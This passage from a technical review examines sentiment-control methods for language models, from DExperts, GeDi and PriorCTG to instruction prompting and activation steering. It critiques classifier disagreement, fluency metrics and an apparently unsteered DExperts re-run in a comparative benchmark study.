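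Nine of the resulting 12 systems can control sentiment alone. Each generated one text for every combination of prompt, target and random seed. With 7,231 prompts from four sets, two targets and three seeds, this gave 43,386 texts per system. The chat models ran twice, once with only an instruction (zero-shot) and once with an instruction and two examples (few-shot).

Three classifiers labelled the texts: the DistilBERT model from the original DExperts tests, a T5 model also trained on SST-2, and the DeBERTa model from the 2024 repetition. The table gives control accuracy, with more weight given to larger prompt sets. BOLT adjusts a bias on the logits for each text until the text passes a classifier and is still probable under a language model.

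| System | Base model | Maximum tokens | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorCTG | GPT-2 Medium | 50 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | GPT-2 Large | 20 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 100 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2, zero-shot | Llama 2 70B | 100 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2, few-shot | Llama 2 70B | 100 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
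| Falcon, zero-shot | Falcon 40B | 100 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | 50 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Falcon, few-shot | Falcon 40B | 100 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large | 50 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 Medium | 50 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 20 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

Lorandi and Belz's comparison, which they call a level playing field, used the same prompts and judges for every system, but the systems kept their own base models and text lengths. For example, GeDi took 2.84 seconds per text and DExperts 0.19, a 15-fold difference, but GeDi's texts could be five times as long, so the difference per token is closer to threefold.

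### Disagreement among the classifiers

GeDi ranks first with two of the three classifiers and fourth with the other. It scored 97.6% with T5 and 81.0% with DeBERTa, a wider gap than that between GeDi's mean and Llama 2's few-shot result. A study using only one of these classifiers would have reported GeDi as either a clear winner or well behind the leaders.

Before using the classifiers, Lorandi and Belz tested them on Yelp reviews with human labels. Recall is the same as sensitivity.

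| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on SST-2 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 88.5 |
| T5, trained on SST-2 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 97.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained on Yelp | 85.7 | 98.0 | 72.9 |

Strangely, DeBERTa, the classifier trained on Yelp, did worst on Yelp. It labeled 27% of the positive reviews negative but only about 1.5% of the negative reviews positive, so it strongly favors the negative label. That fits GeDi's results, which were almost perfect for the negative target and weaker and more variable for the positive one. If GeDi hit the negative target every time, its overall score of 81.0% means that DeBERTa labeled only 62% of GeDi's positive-target texts positive.

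But DeBERTa's results did not follow this pattern for every system. If DeBERTa made errors at the same rates as on Yelp, no system could score above 85.7%, yet PriorCTG scored 92.3%. Something about GeDi's positive texts must keep DeBERTa from classifying them as positive. PriorCTG's original evaluation also used this classifier, which may have influenced the system's development.

A majority vote of the three classifiers puts GeDi first with 97.4%, ahead of DisCup (92.9%) and PriorCTG (92.4%). Lorandi and Belz preferred the average because DeBERTa agreed least with the other two classifiers and would usually be outvoted. This is a reasonable concern, since DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same film-review sentences from SST-2 and probably share some mistakes. Averaging only reduces the problem, because those two classifiers still contribute two thirds of the score. The order of the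 top three is therefore unsettled. All three lead PPLM by more than 15 points with DistilBERT and T5, but GeDi's lead shrinks to about 8 points with DeBERTa.

### Perplexity and SLOR

To measure fluency, the study uses SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, alongside perplexity. For a text S of n tokens it is

SLOR = (1/n) × [ln P(S) − ln Pᵤ(S)]

P(S) is the probability that the scoring model assigns to the text. Pᵤ(S) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without any context. A higher SLOR counts as better.

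Suppose two tokens in a chemistry text are "the" and "ytterbium". "The" has a probability of 0.05 without context and 0.5 in context, and "ytterbium" has a probability of 0.000001 without context and 0.001 in context. The perplexity of the pair is about 45, almost entirely because of "ytterbium". In SLOR, "the" contributes ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, and "ytterbium" contributes ln(0.001/0.000001), or 6.9, for an average of 4.6. The rare word improves the SLOR score because the context makes it a thousand times as likely.

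The next table shows the sentiment results, averaged over GPT-2 XL and BLOOM 1B7, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The zero-shot and few-shot versions each have their own rank.

| System | Perplexity | Rank | SLOR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 17.0 | 1 | 13.23 | 1 |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 2 | 12.90 | 3 |
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 46.8 | 3 | 12.93 | 2 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 4 | 11.92 | 7 |
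| PriorCTG | 74.6 | 5 | 12.01 | 6 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 6 | 11.55 | 9 |
| DisCup | 117.5 | 7 | 11.43 | 10 |
| CAT-PAW | 128.8 | 8 | 10.69 | 11 |
| Llama 2, few-shot | 1,481 | 9 | 12.63 | 5 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 1,911 | 10 | 12.66 | 4 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 4,326 | 11 | 11.65 | 8 |

Lorandi and Belz conclude that perplexity and SLOR rank systems very differently, but the chat models cause nearly all of the difference. Among the seven specialized systems, only DExperts and PriorCTG swap places, and the correlation between the two measures is −0.98 (negative because low perplexity and high SLOR are both good).

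The study attributes the chat models' huge perplexities to the scoring models' bias against fluent but less common text, a bias that SLOR corrects. But a few broken texts could also raise the mean perplexity this much while barely affecting the mean SLOR, which averages logarithms. The median perplexity would show which explanation is right, but the study reports only means.

The SLOR values also look too high. A SLOR of 12.9 requires the tokens' context-free probabilities to have a geometric mean of at most 1 in 400,000. Even if every token were equally likely, the probability would be higher, at about 1 in 50,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary and 1 in 250,000 for BLOOM's, and real text consists mostly of common words. This may be because Lorandi and Belz took the context-free probabilities from the language models instead of from word counts. Without context, a language model estimates how likely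 a token is to begin a text, and this probability is tiny for most tokens from the middle of a sentence. In that case, their SLOR does not correct for rare words as intended.

### DExperts at 50%

On the neutral prompts, DExperts had a control accuracy of 50.53% in the re-run, compared with the 95.4% that Lorandi and Belz list as the original result. No other system's accuracy fell by even half as much.

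The study's appendix suggests a reason, as it lists "alpha=0.0" among the settings for DExperts. Alpha is the steering strength, and at zero GPT-2 Large generates text as it would without steering. Liu and colleagues used ±3.2. The other listed settings that matter, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a maximum of 20 tokens, match theirs.

An unsteered model should score 50%. With 30,000 texts, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so 50.53% is compatible with exactly 50%. The three classifiers' scores differ by at most 0.2 points. On the other three prompt sets, the published averages imply a score of about 50.1%. Steering that was active but poorly chosen would be very unlikely to produce a score near 50% every time.

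A score of 50% doesn't by itself prove that alpha was 0. An alpha of 3.2 for both targets would also have given 50%, because about 94% of the text would have been positive each time. But DExperts would then have scored about 94% on the positive target and 6% on the negative one. Lorandi and Belz comment on much smaller imbalances in GeDi and DisCup and mention none for DExperts. Damaged expert models could also have produced the score, but the listed setting would explain it without them.

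DisCup steered the same base model on the same neutral prompts, also for up to 20 tokens, and scored 92.18%, close to its original 94.31%. The prompts and the scoring therefore worked. Gu and colleagues had also run DExperts on GPT-2 Medium and found that it made text more positive.

The explanation is still inferred from the published settings, but the texts Lorandi and Belz released with their code could confirm it. If about half of the DExperts texts are positive for each target, the steering was off. Either way, the 50.53% figure does not measure how well DExperts works at the strength its inventors chose.

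### Effect on the study's conclusions

Lorandi and Belz could compare eight re-run scores with original ones. Six concern sentiment and two concern topic.

| System | Property | Prompts | Original | Re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorCTG | Sentiment | PPLM | 99.7 | 91.59 | −8.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | PPLM | 52.08 | 65.24 | +13.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | PPLM | 80.12 | 64.92 | −15.2 |
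| PPLM | Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8 | 82.22 | +3.4 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | Neutral | 95.4 | 50.53 | −44.9 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | Neutral | 94.31 | 92.18 | −2.1 |
| PriorCTG | Topic | PPLM | 97.8 | 89.68 | −8.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | PPLM | 49.09 | 76.51 | +27.4 |

The reported correlation between the original and re-run scores is 0.31, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Without the DExperts pair, it is 0.74. The reason for excluding that pair is a setting in the appendix, not its score, which makes the exclusion less suspect. The remaining seven pairs, from five systems, are still very few. If original and re-run scores were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.74 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

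Lorandi and Belz write that most systems did worse than originally reported. The mean score over all eight pairs fell from 80.9 to 76.6, but without DExperts it rose from 78.8 to 80.3, with four scores lower and three higher. With DExperts excluded, the evidence no longer suggests that published scores are generally inflated.

Large individual differences remain, and some may come from comparing different measures. In the 2023 survey, Lorandi and Belz list CAT-PAW's sentiment result as an average probability of positive text, not a percentage of texts with the target sentiment. If the original 52.08 is also an average probability, the rise to 65.24 means little. PPLM's change is within the margin of error, because the re-run used only 210 texts on these prefixes.

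PriorCTG's drop is harder to dismiss. Lorandi and Belz measured 99.3% for the version with "extend" in their 2024 repetition, but 91.59% for it on the same prefixes in the comparative study. The new judges can explain part of this, but PriorCTG scored only 92.3% over all four prompt sets with DeBERTa, the judge in the earlier test. Some other setting probably differed too.

Scores from different classifiers can differ by more than 16 points on the same texts, and published scores measured by different classifiers are not comparable. The case for testing systems under common conditions rests mainly on these two findings. Neither depends on the DExperts run, so the case is still a good one.

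DExperts had the highest distinct-1 of all the systems, but the diversity the study praised was apparently that of plain GPT-2 Large. Its results are more useful as an accidental baseline. Compared with this baseline, DisCup raised perplexity from 65 to 118 and lowered distinct-2 from 56.1% to 52.8%, although differences in sampling may have contributed.

### Other weak results

MultiCTG, like DExperts, scored at chance level. In a test that combined two sentiments with four topics, it produced the right sentiment in 50.1% of texts, the right topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%. Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. In the 2024 repetition, it had scored 84.9% on sentiment and 84.5% on topic, even though it also had to avoid toxic text, which should have made the task harder. The later run almost certainly failed, though the listed settings don't show why.

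CAT-PAW may have performed worse because its settings steered the model too weakly. It ran on GPT-2 Medium with three adjustments per token, like PPLM, but its step size was 0.02, compared with 0.1 for PPLM. The appendix also lists "activate alter scale=False". Judging by its name, this setting may have switched off the token-by-token changes in steering strength that distinguish CAT-PAW.

The few-shot results have a more visible problem, because for 70% of the prompts neither example expressed an opinion. The one labeled as positive was a factual sentence about the Moon's interior cooling and contracting, and the one labeled as negative compared the size of a test article with that of a sail that a company planned to fly in 2016. A chat model that followed these examples would write neutral text, which a classifier with two labels would get wrong about half the time. Lorandi and Belz conclude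 that examples don't help with this task, since adding them lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 90.7% to 82.1% and Falcon's from 79.8% to 65.8%, but examples with clear sentiment might well have helped.

These prompts also bear on the claim that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Given only an instruction, Llama 2 came within two points of the best system and beat four of the seven specialized ones, including DExperts, which appears to have been run without steering. On DeBERTa's scores, Llama 2 also ranked above DisCup and GeDi.

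### Default settings and unsteered controls

Lorandi and Belz ran each system as a black box with its default settings. This prevents them from tuning the systems they favor, but "default" can mean the values given in a paper or the values a program uses when nobody specifies any. A steering program may well apply no steering unless told to. The appendix entry for DExperts includes housekeeping options such as "resume=False", which suggests that someone copied all of the program's options. Because the study prints these lists, a reader can trace the 50% to a likely cause.

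The study reports no results for an unsteered base model, although GPT-2 Large could have generated all 43,386 texts in about 70 minutes at the speed Liu and colleagues measured. DExperts would have matched this control in perplexity and diversity as well as accuracy, which would have been hard to overlook. The control would also have provided a baseline for the other systems on the three prompt sets that nobody had balanced for GPT-2.

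Even a small trial with the original classifier would have been enough to distinguish between the two possible answers, 50% and 95%. With 100 neutral prompts and one text per target, the margin of error is about 7 points.

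## Sentiment steering on newer models

GPT-2 only continues text, so given the prompt "write something positive", it continues the sentence instead of following the instruction. Since about 2022, developers have routinely trained their models further on instructions paired with good responses, which is known as instruction tuning. Users can ask these models for a cheerful continuation, which raises the question of whether experts, reward models or steering matrices are still needed.

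An instruction requires no extra training, works through interfaces that return only text, and tends to work better as models improve. But it has no numerical strength setting, a base model without instruction tuning may largely ignore it, and the text that follows it can push the output toward the opposite sentiment.

### Instructions for base models

Pei and colleagues had OPT-6.7B, which has no instruction tuning, continue the openings of film reviews, and measured sentiment with a BERT classifier trained on IMDb reviews. An instruction announcing a very positive text raised the share of negative reviews that the model turned positive from 14.1% to 36.5%. An instruction announcing a very negative text raised the share of positive reviews that it turned negative from 16.8% to 30.7%. PREADD, which amplifies the effect of the same instructions, raised these shares to 62.4% and 63.1%. FUDGE,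 which needs a trained classifier, reached 55.1% and 53.2%.

Perplexity was about 50 without steering. The instruction alone barely changed it, but PREADD raised it to between 67 and 69. For this model, then, the instruction provided a usable signal that was too weak by itself.

*Palette of Language Models* uses an instruction in a similar way. One copy of the base model reads the instruction and another does not. Leaving out scaling constants and a small correction term, the method scores each token as

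log P(token) + s · c · log P(token | instruction)

where s is the steering strength and c = 1 + 1/σ(P(token | instruction)). The logistic function σ keeps c between about 2.4 and 3, with the higher values for tokens that are improbable under the instruction. The method therefore penalizes those tokens slightly more than a fixed weight would.

*Palette of Language Models* compared seven methods, including the unsteered model, on turning negative film reviews positive. Sentiment scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.21 to 0.41 for MPT-7B. Evidently, reversing the sentiment of a text isn't easy even with a newer base model.

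### The DExperts prompts with instruction-tuned models

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) merged the three DExperts prompt sets and took 50 prompts. They asked for positive continuations with the instruction "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and did not try to improve its wording. In a second version they added two examples.

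Most of the rest of the DExperts test also changed. The models were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters and in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Every method generated one continuation per prompt instead of 25. Three crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 10 for positivity and fluency, and one of the researchers wrote continuations as a human baseline.

| Model and method | Positivity | Fluency |
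|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 8.04 | 7.48 |
| Mistral, unsteered | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| Mistral, DExperts | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| Mistral, FUDGE | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| Mistral Instruct, FUDGE | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| Mistral Instruct, instruction | 8.11 | 7.44 |
| Mistral Instruct, instruction and examples | 7.69 | 7.41 |
| Falcon Instruct, instruction and examples | 7.96 | 7.22 |
| MPT Instruct, instruction and examples | 8.02 | 7.28 |

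The plain instruction matched the human writer, while DExperts gained only 0.13 points over the unsteered model and lost fluency. Without a score for unsteered Mistral Instruct, it is unclear whether part of the instruction's lead comes from instruction tuning, which may make a model's output more positive in general. But FUDGE also ran on Mistral Instruct and scored 0.62 points lower than the instruction.

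Ashok and Póczos give an average standard deviation of 0.51 for positivity, but it is unclear what this measures, so the ranking may not be reliable. If it is the spread over the 50 prompts, the gap of 0.72 between DExperts and the instruction is about seven standard errors. If it is the uncertainty of each average, the gap could easily be due to chance. The scale was also compressed, with only 0.78 points between the unsteered model and the human.

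Merging the prompt sets hides performance on the harder part of the original test, since only about a quarter of a random draw from all 10,000 prompts would be negative. One published example uses a prompt that is hard to continue positively, "And ignorance of them contributes". Mistral Instruct continued it with "to the overall quality of life", followed by praise of education. The words are positive, but the sentence makes no sense. DExperts wrote that ignorance contributes to the spread of misinformation, which is coherent but not positive.

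Lorandi and Belz also found that Llama 2, given only an instruction, performed nearly as well as the best specialized system, though they too left out the opposing prompts.

### Activation steering

While a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next layer. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations. In the version by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the program runs the model on two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. During generation it replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

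h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two texts and c is the steering strength. DExperts instead takes its difference between the logits of two tuned models. Activation steering needs no tuned models and almost no extra computation, but the user must have access to the model's internals. In one example, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

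Turner and colleagues reused the film-review test of Pei and colleagues with OPT-6.7B and Llama 3 8B. They scored the results with a different sentiment classifier, SiEBERT, but copied the older methods' scores. With OPT, activation steering turned 56.4% of negative reviews positive, compared with the 36.5% that Pei and colleagues had reported for prompting with an instruction.

That comparison is misleading because the unsteered model scored 44.5% in the new test and 14.1% in the old one. If the copied score were comparable, it would mean that asking for positive text made it rarer. Relative to the unsteered score in its own experiment, activation steering added 12 percentage points, the instruction 22 and PREADD 48. For steering toward negative text, where the two unsteered scores are nearly equal, activation steering added 26 points, the instruction 14 and PREADD 46.

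Turner and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and reported that it persisted under other settings, including those of Pei and colleagues. The different judge may be the cause. They also used much narrower sampling (p = 0.3), which helps explain why their unsteered OPT had a perplexity of about 9 instead of 50. Their claim to the best result for turning negative reviews positive compares their method on Llama 3 (66.9%) with PREADD on the older OPT (62.4%).

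*From Black Box to Controller* keeps more of the DExperts test. Its method, NeuroSteer, amplifies selected internal features of GPT-2. With it, 99.20% of outputs were positive on the neutral prompts and 99.19% on the negative ones, compared with the best earlier scores of 94.57% and 57.26%. But perplexity rose from 29.28 without steering to 125.80, more than a fourfold increase. The nearly equal scores on neutral and negative prompts suggest that, at this strength, the prompt's tone has little effect on the output. A user would need to check whether the output still responds to the prompt's content.

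Some newer work does not score generated text. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, steered GPT-2 Small on template sentences and measured how much more probable a set of positive words became than a set of negative ones. With one fixed steering direction for all sentences, two selection methods produced about 94% of the requested average change, but none of their runs met the accuracy target for individual sentences. This measure is precise and takes little compute, but it can't show whether the model would write a coherent positive paragraph.

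### Broader tests of instructions and activation steering

The largest direct comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested steering toward concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge rather than sentiment. Instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, answered ordinary requests while working in one of 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, on relevance to the request and on fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, as when an answer mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the request.

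Prompting with an instruction written by another language model scored 0.894 on average. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept. Their own trained variant scored 0.543. The instruction's score also increased the most with the larger model, from about 0.71 to 1.07.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, had scored only 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled data to select features and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning, which was below the score for prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to imitate how an instruction changes the activations, with a separate strength for each token. The method compared favorably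 with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained stronger for complex instructions.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested steering toward emotions, which are closer to sentiment. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions while expressing emotions such as sadness, and used a classifier to judge success. The success rate was 4.3% without an instruction, 69.3% with one, and 52.7% with the best activation steering method. At a high strength, that method's sad definition of art broke down into repeated phrases about loss and grief.

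Guardieiro and colleagues' method combines an instruction with a numerical setting. At each step a model computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The method adds a constant B to the scores behind these weights for every instruction token, which multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by e^B. Success rose to 88.0%. SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention, reached 92.7%, but at a high setting the model ignored the question about art and only described its sadness. Guardieiro and colleagues explain both results as a competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. Their argument suggests that boosting should help most when the prompt has the opposite sentiment to the instruction, but the example question they print for sadness is neutral.

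### Requests for a degree of sentiment

Prompts can specify the intensity of an emotion in words. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) requested emotions at five intensities, and accuracy rose steadily from 59.6% at "very low" to 79.9% at "very high". Stronger wording evidently makes an emotion easier to recognize. But accuracy measures only whether the right emotion is present, so these results don't show that the text had the requested intensity.

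*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares putting a number in the instruction, such as "formality: 2/7", with setting a numerical steering coefficient. A language model rated the results on the same seven-point scale. On 30 of 35 dimensions, adjusting the steering coefficient changed the ratings more than adjusting the number in the instruction. This gives users a wider range, though not necessarily the exact level they request.

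In *SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026), the user picks a sentence in a story or review and a target sentiment between −1 and 1, and the program writes a replacement. The paper measures how far the replacement's sentiment is from the target. The method requires retraining, so it isn't a decoding-time method in the DExperts sense. The model is ModernBERT, an encoder with up to 395 million parameters that reads the text on both sides of a gap.

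Masoudian and colleagues scored every training sentence with VADER, a program that rates sentiment using rules and a list of human-rated words. They rounded the scores to the nearest 0.1 and put a token for the rounded score before each sentence. They hid 40% of the other tokens and trained the model to restore them. To change a sentence's sentiment, the system replaces its sentiment token, hides all its words and fills them in one at a time.

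The main measure is the mean absolute deviation between the target and VADER's score for the new sentence. If the targets are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a program that always writes neutral sentences (score 0) would have a mean deviation of 0.5. The table also gives the correlation between targets and scores.

| Method | Stories, deviation | Stories, correlation | Reviews, deviation | Reviews, correlation |
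|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Prompted Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Prompted GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Prompted OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, activation steering | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned with sentiment tokens | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SENSESHIFT, trained on the same kind of text | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
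| SENSESHIFT, trained on the other kind | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Activation steering did no better than always producing neutral text would have, which is evidence against the idea that a numerical strength setting automatically gives fine control over sentiment. Doubling the strength may not double the sentiment, and the same strength can affect two sentences differently.

SENSESHIFT had the lowest deviation, but VADER supplied both its training values and its test scores. The prompted models were given a target number without having learned VADER's scale. If a model writes a mildly pleased sentence for a target of 0.3 and VADER scores it 0.6, the difference counts as an error. Correlation is less affected by a consistent difference in scale, and on that measure OSS-120B, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, tied with SENSESHIFT on stories and was slightly ahead on reviews.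 It could apparently order degrees of sentiment about as well as SENSESHIFT.

A human study compared SENSESHIFT only with the tuned Gemma 2 2B. Annotators preferred SENSESHIFT's sentiment in 31.0% of cases and Gemma's in 28.3%. These percentages are consistent with 113 judgments, which would make the counts 35 and 32, a difference far too small to establish a preference. Masoudian and colleagues note that stronger models might narrow the gap. Deviation fell as the prompted Gemma grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable than any in this table.

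*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varies how detailed a request is instead of its intensity. Its sentiment targets range from a general aim, such as high enthusiasm, to a strategy, such as celebratory emphasis, to specific features of the wording that a program can check.

### Steering base models in eleven languages

The multilingual lexicon study from November 2026 tests steering on the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models have no instruction tuning, which makes instructions a weaker alternative to steering. Because several of the study's languages have few labeled sentences for training a classifier, the steering vector comes from word lists. The method subtracts the model's average activations for strongly negative words from its average activations for strongly positive ones, then adds the result to selected parts of the activations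 at every decoding step.

Each model continued the study's neutral sentences with up to 128 tokens. A continuation counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 detected the target sentiment and a second program detected the right language. The table gives success rates in percent for a vector built from the word lists of all 11 languages.

| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
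| English | 94.3 | 45.1 | 65.8 |
| Indonesian | 82.0 | 46.8 | 37.0 |
| Basque | 60.7 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Javanese | 37.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The combined lists helped Gemma in Basque, where it scored 54.7% with English words alone, but hurt Qwen in Chinese, where its score fell from 53.4% to 48.0%. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* attributes this partly to the length of the multilingual vector, which in Gemma was about 2.5 times that of the typical activation vector for Javanese.

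These rates are slightly optimistic because each is the highest of the rates from three layer settings. The main comparisons are with the unsteered models and between word lists, not with instructions, so the study shows that steering can work on base models but not that it works better than instructions.

### Diffusion models and the 15 prefixes

Diffusion language models start from masked or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions over repeated passes, so methods that adjust only the next token don't suit them. Huang and Tang tested their diffusion model, CtrlDiff, on PPLM's 15 openings.

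*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steers four diffusion models toward a sentiment, a topic and a level of formality at once. On two of them, MDLM and SEDD, uniform steering produced text that passed the classifiers but was garbled, with a perplexity above 250. This is the same trade-off between control and fluency seen in earlier models. An adaptive version produced coherent text with the same classifier confidence.

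### What remains of the DExperts test

Few newer studies keep both the prompts and the judge.

| Study | Base model | Prompts | Judge | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Film reviews | BERT trained on IMDb | Instruction, FUDGE |
| *Palette of Language Models* | Llama 2 7B, Pythia 12B, MPT-7B | Film reviews | Twitter classifier | FUDGE, PREADD |
| Ashok and Póczos | Mistral, Falcon and MPT, 7B | DExperts sets, merged | Crowd ratings | Instruction, human writer |
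| Turner and colleagues | OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B | Film reviews | SiEBERT | Copied scores |
| Masoudian and colleagues | ModernBERT | Gaps in stories and reviews | VADER | Prompted, tuned and steered models |
| *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | New neutral sentences | GPT-4.1 | Unsteered model, English word list |
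| Huang and Tang | CtrlDiff | PPLM openings | Sentiment classifier | Scores from 2019 |

DExperts is still used as a baseline. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) tests it and GeDi alongside a plain instruction. None of the studies in the table reports separate scores for an instruction-tuned model on the 2,500 negative DExperts prompts, with and without a request for positive text. The older methods differed most on these prompts, and their negative text would also make an instruction to write positively hardest to follow.
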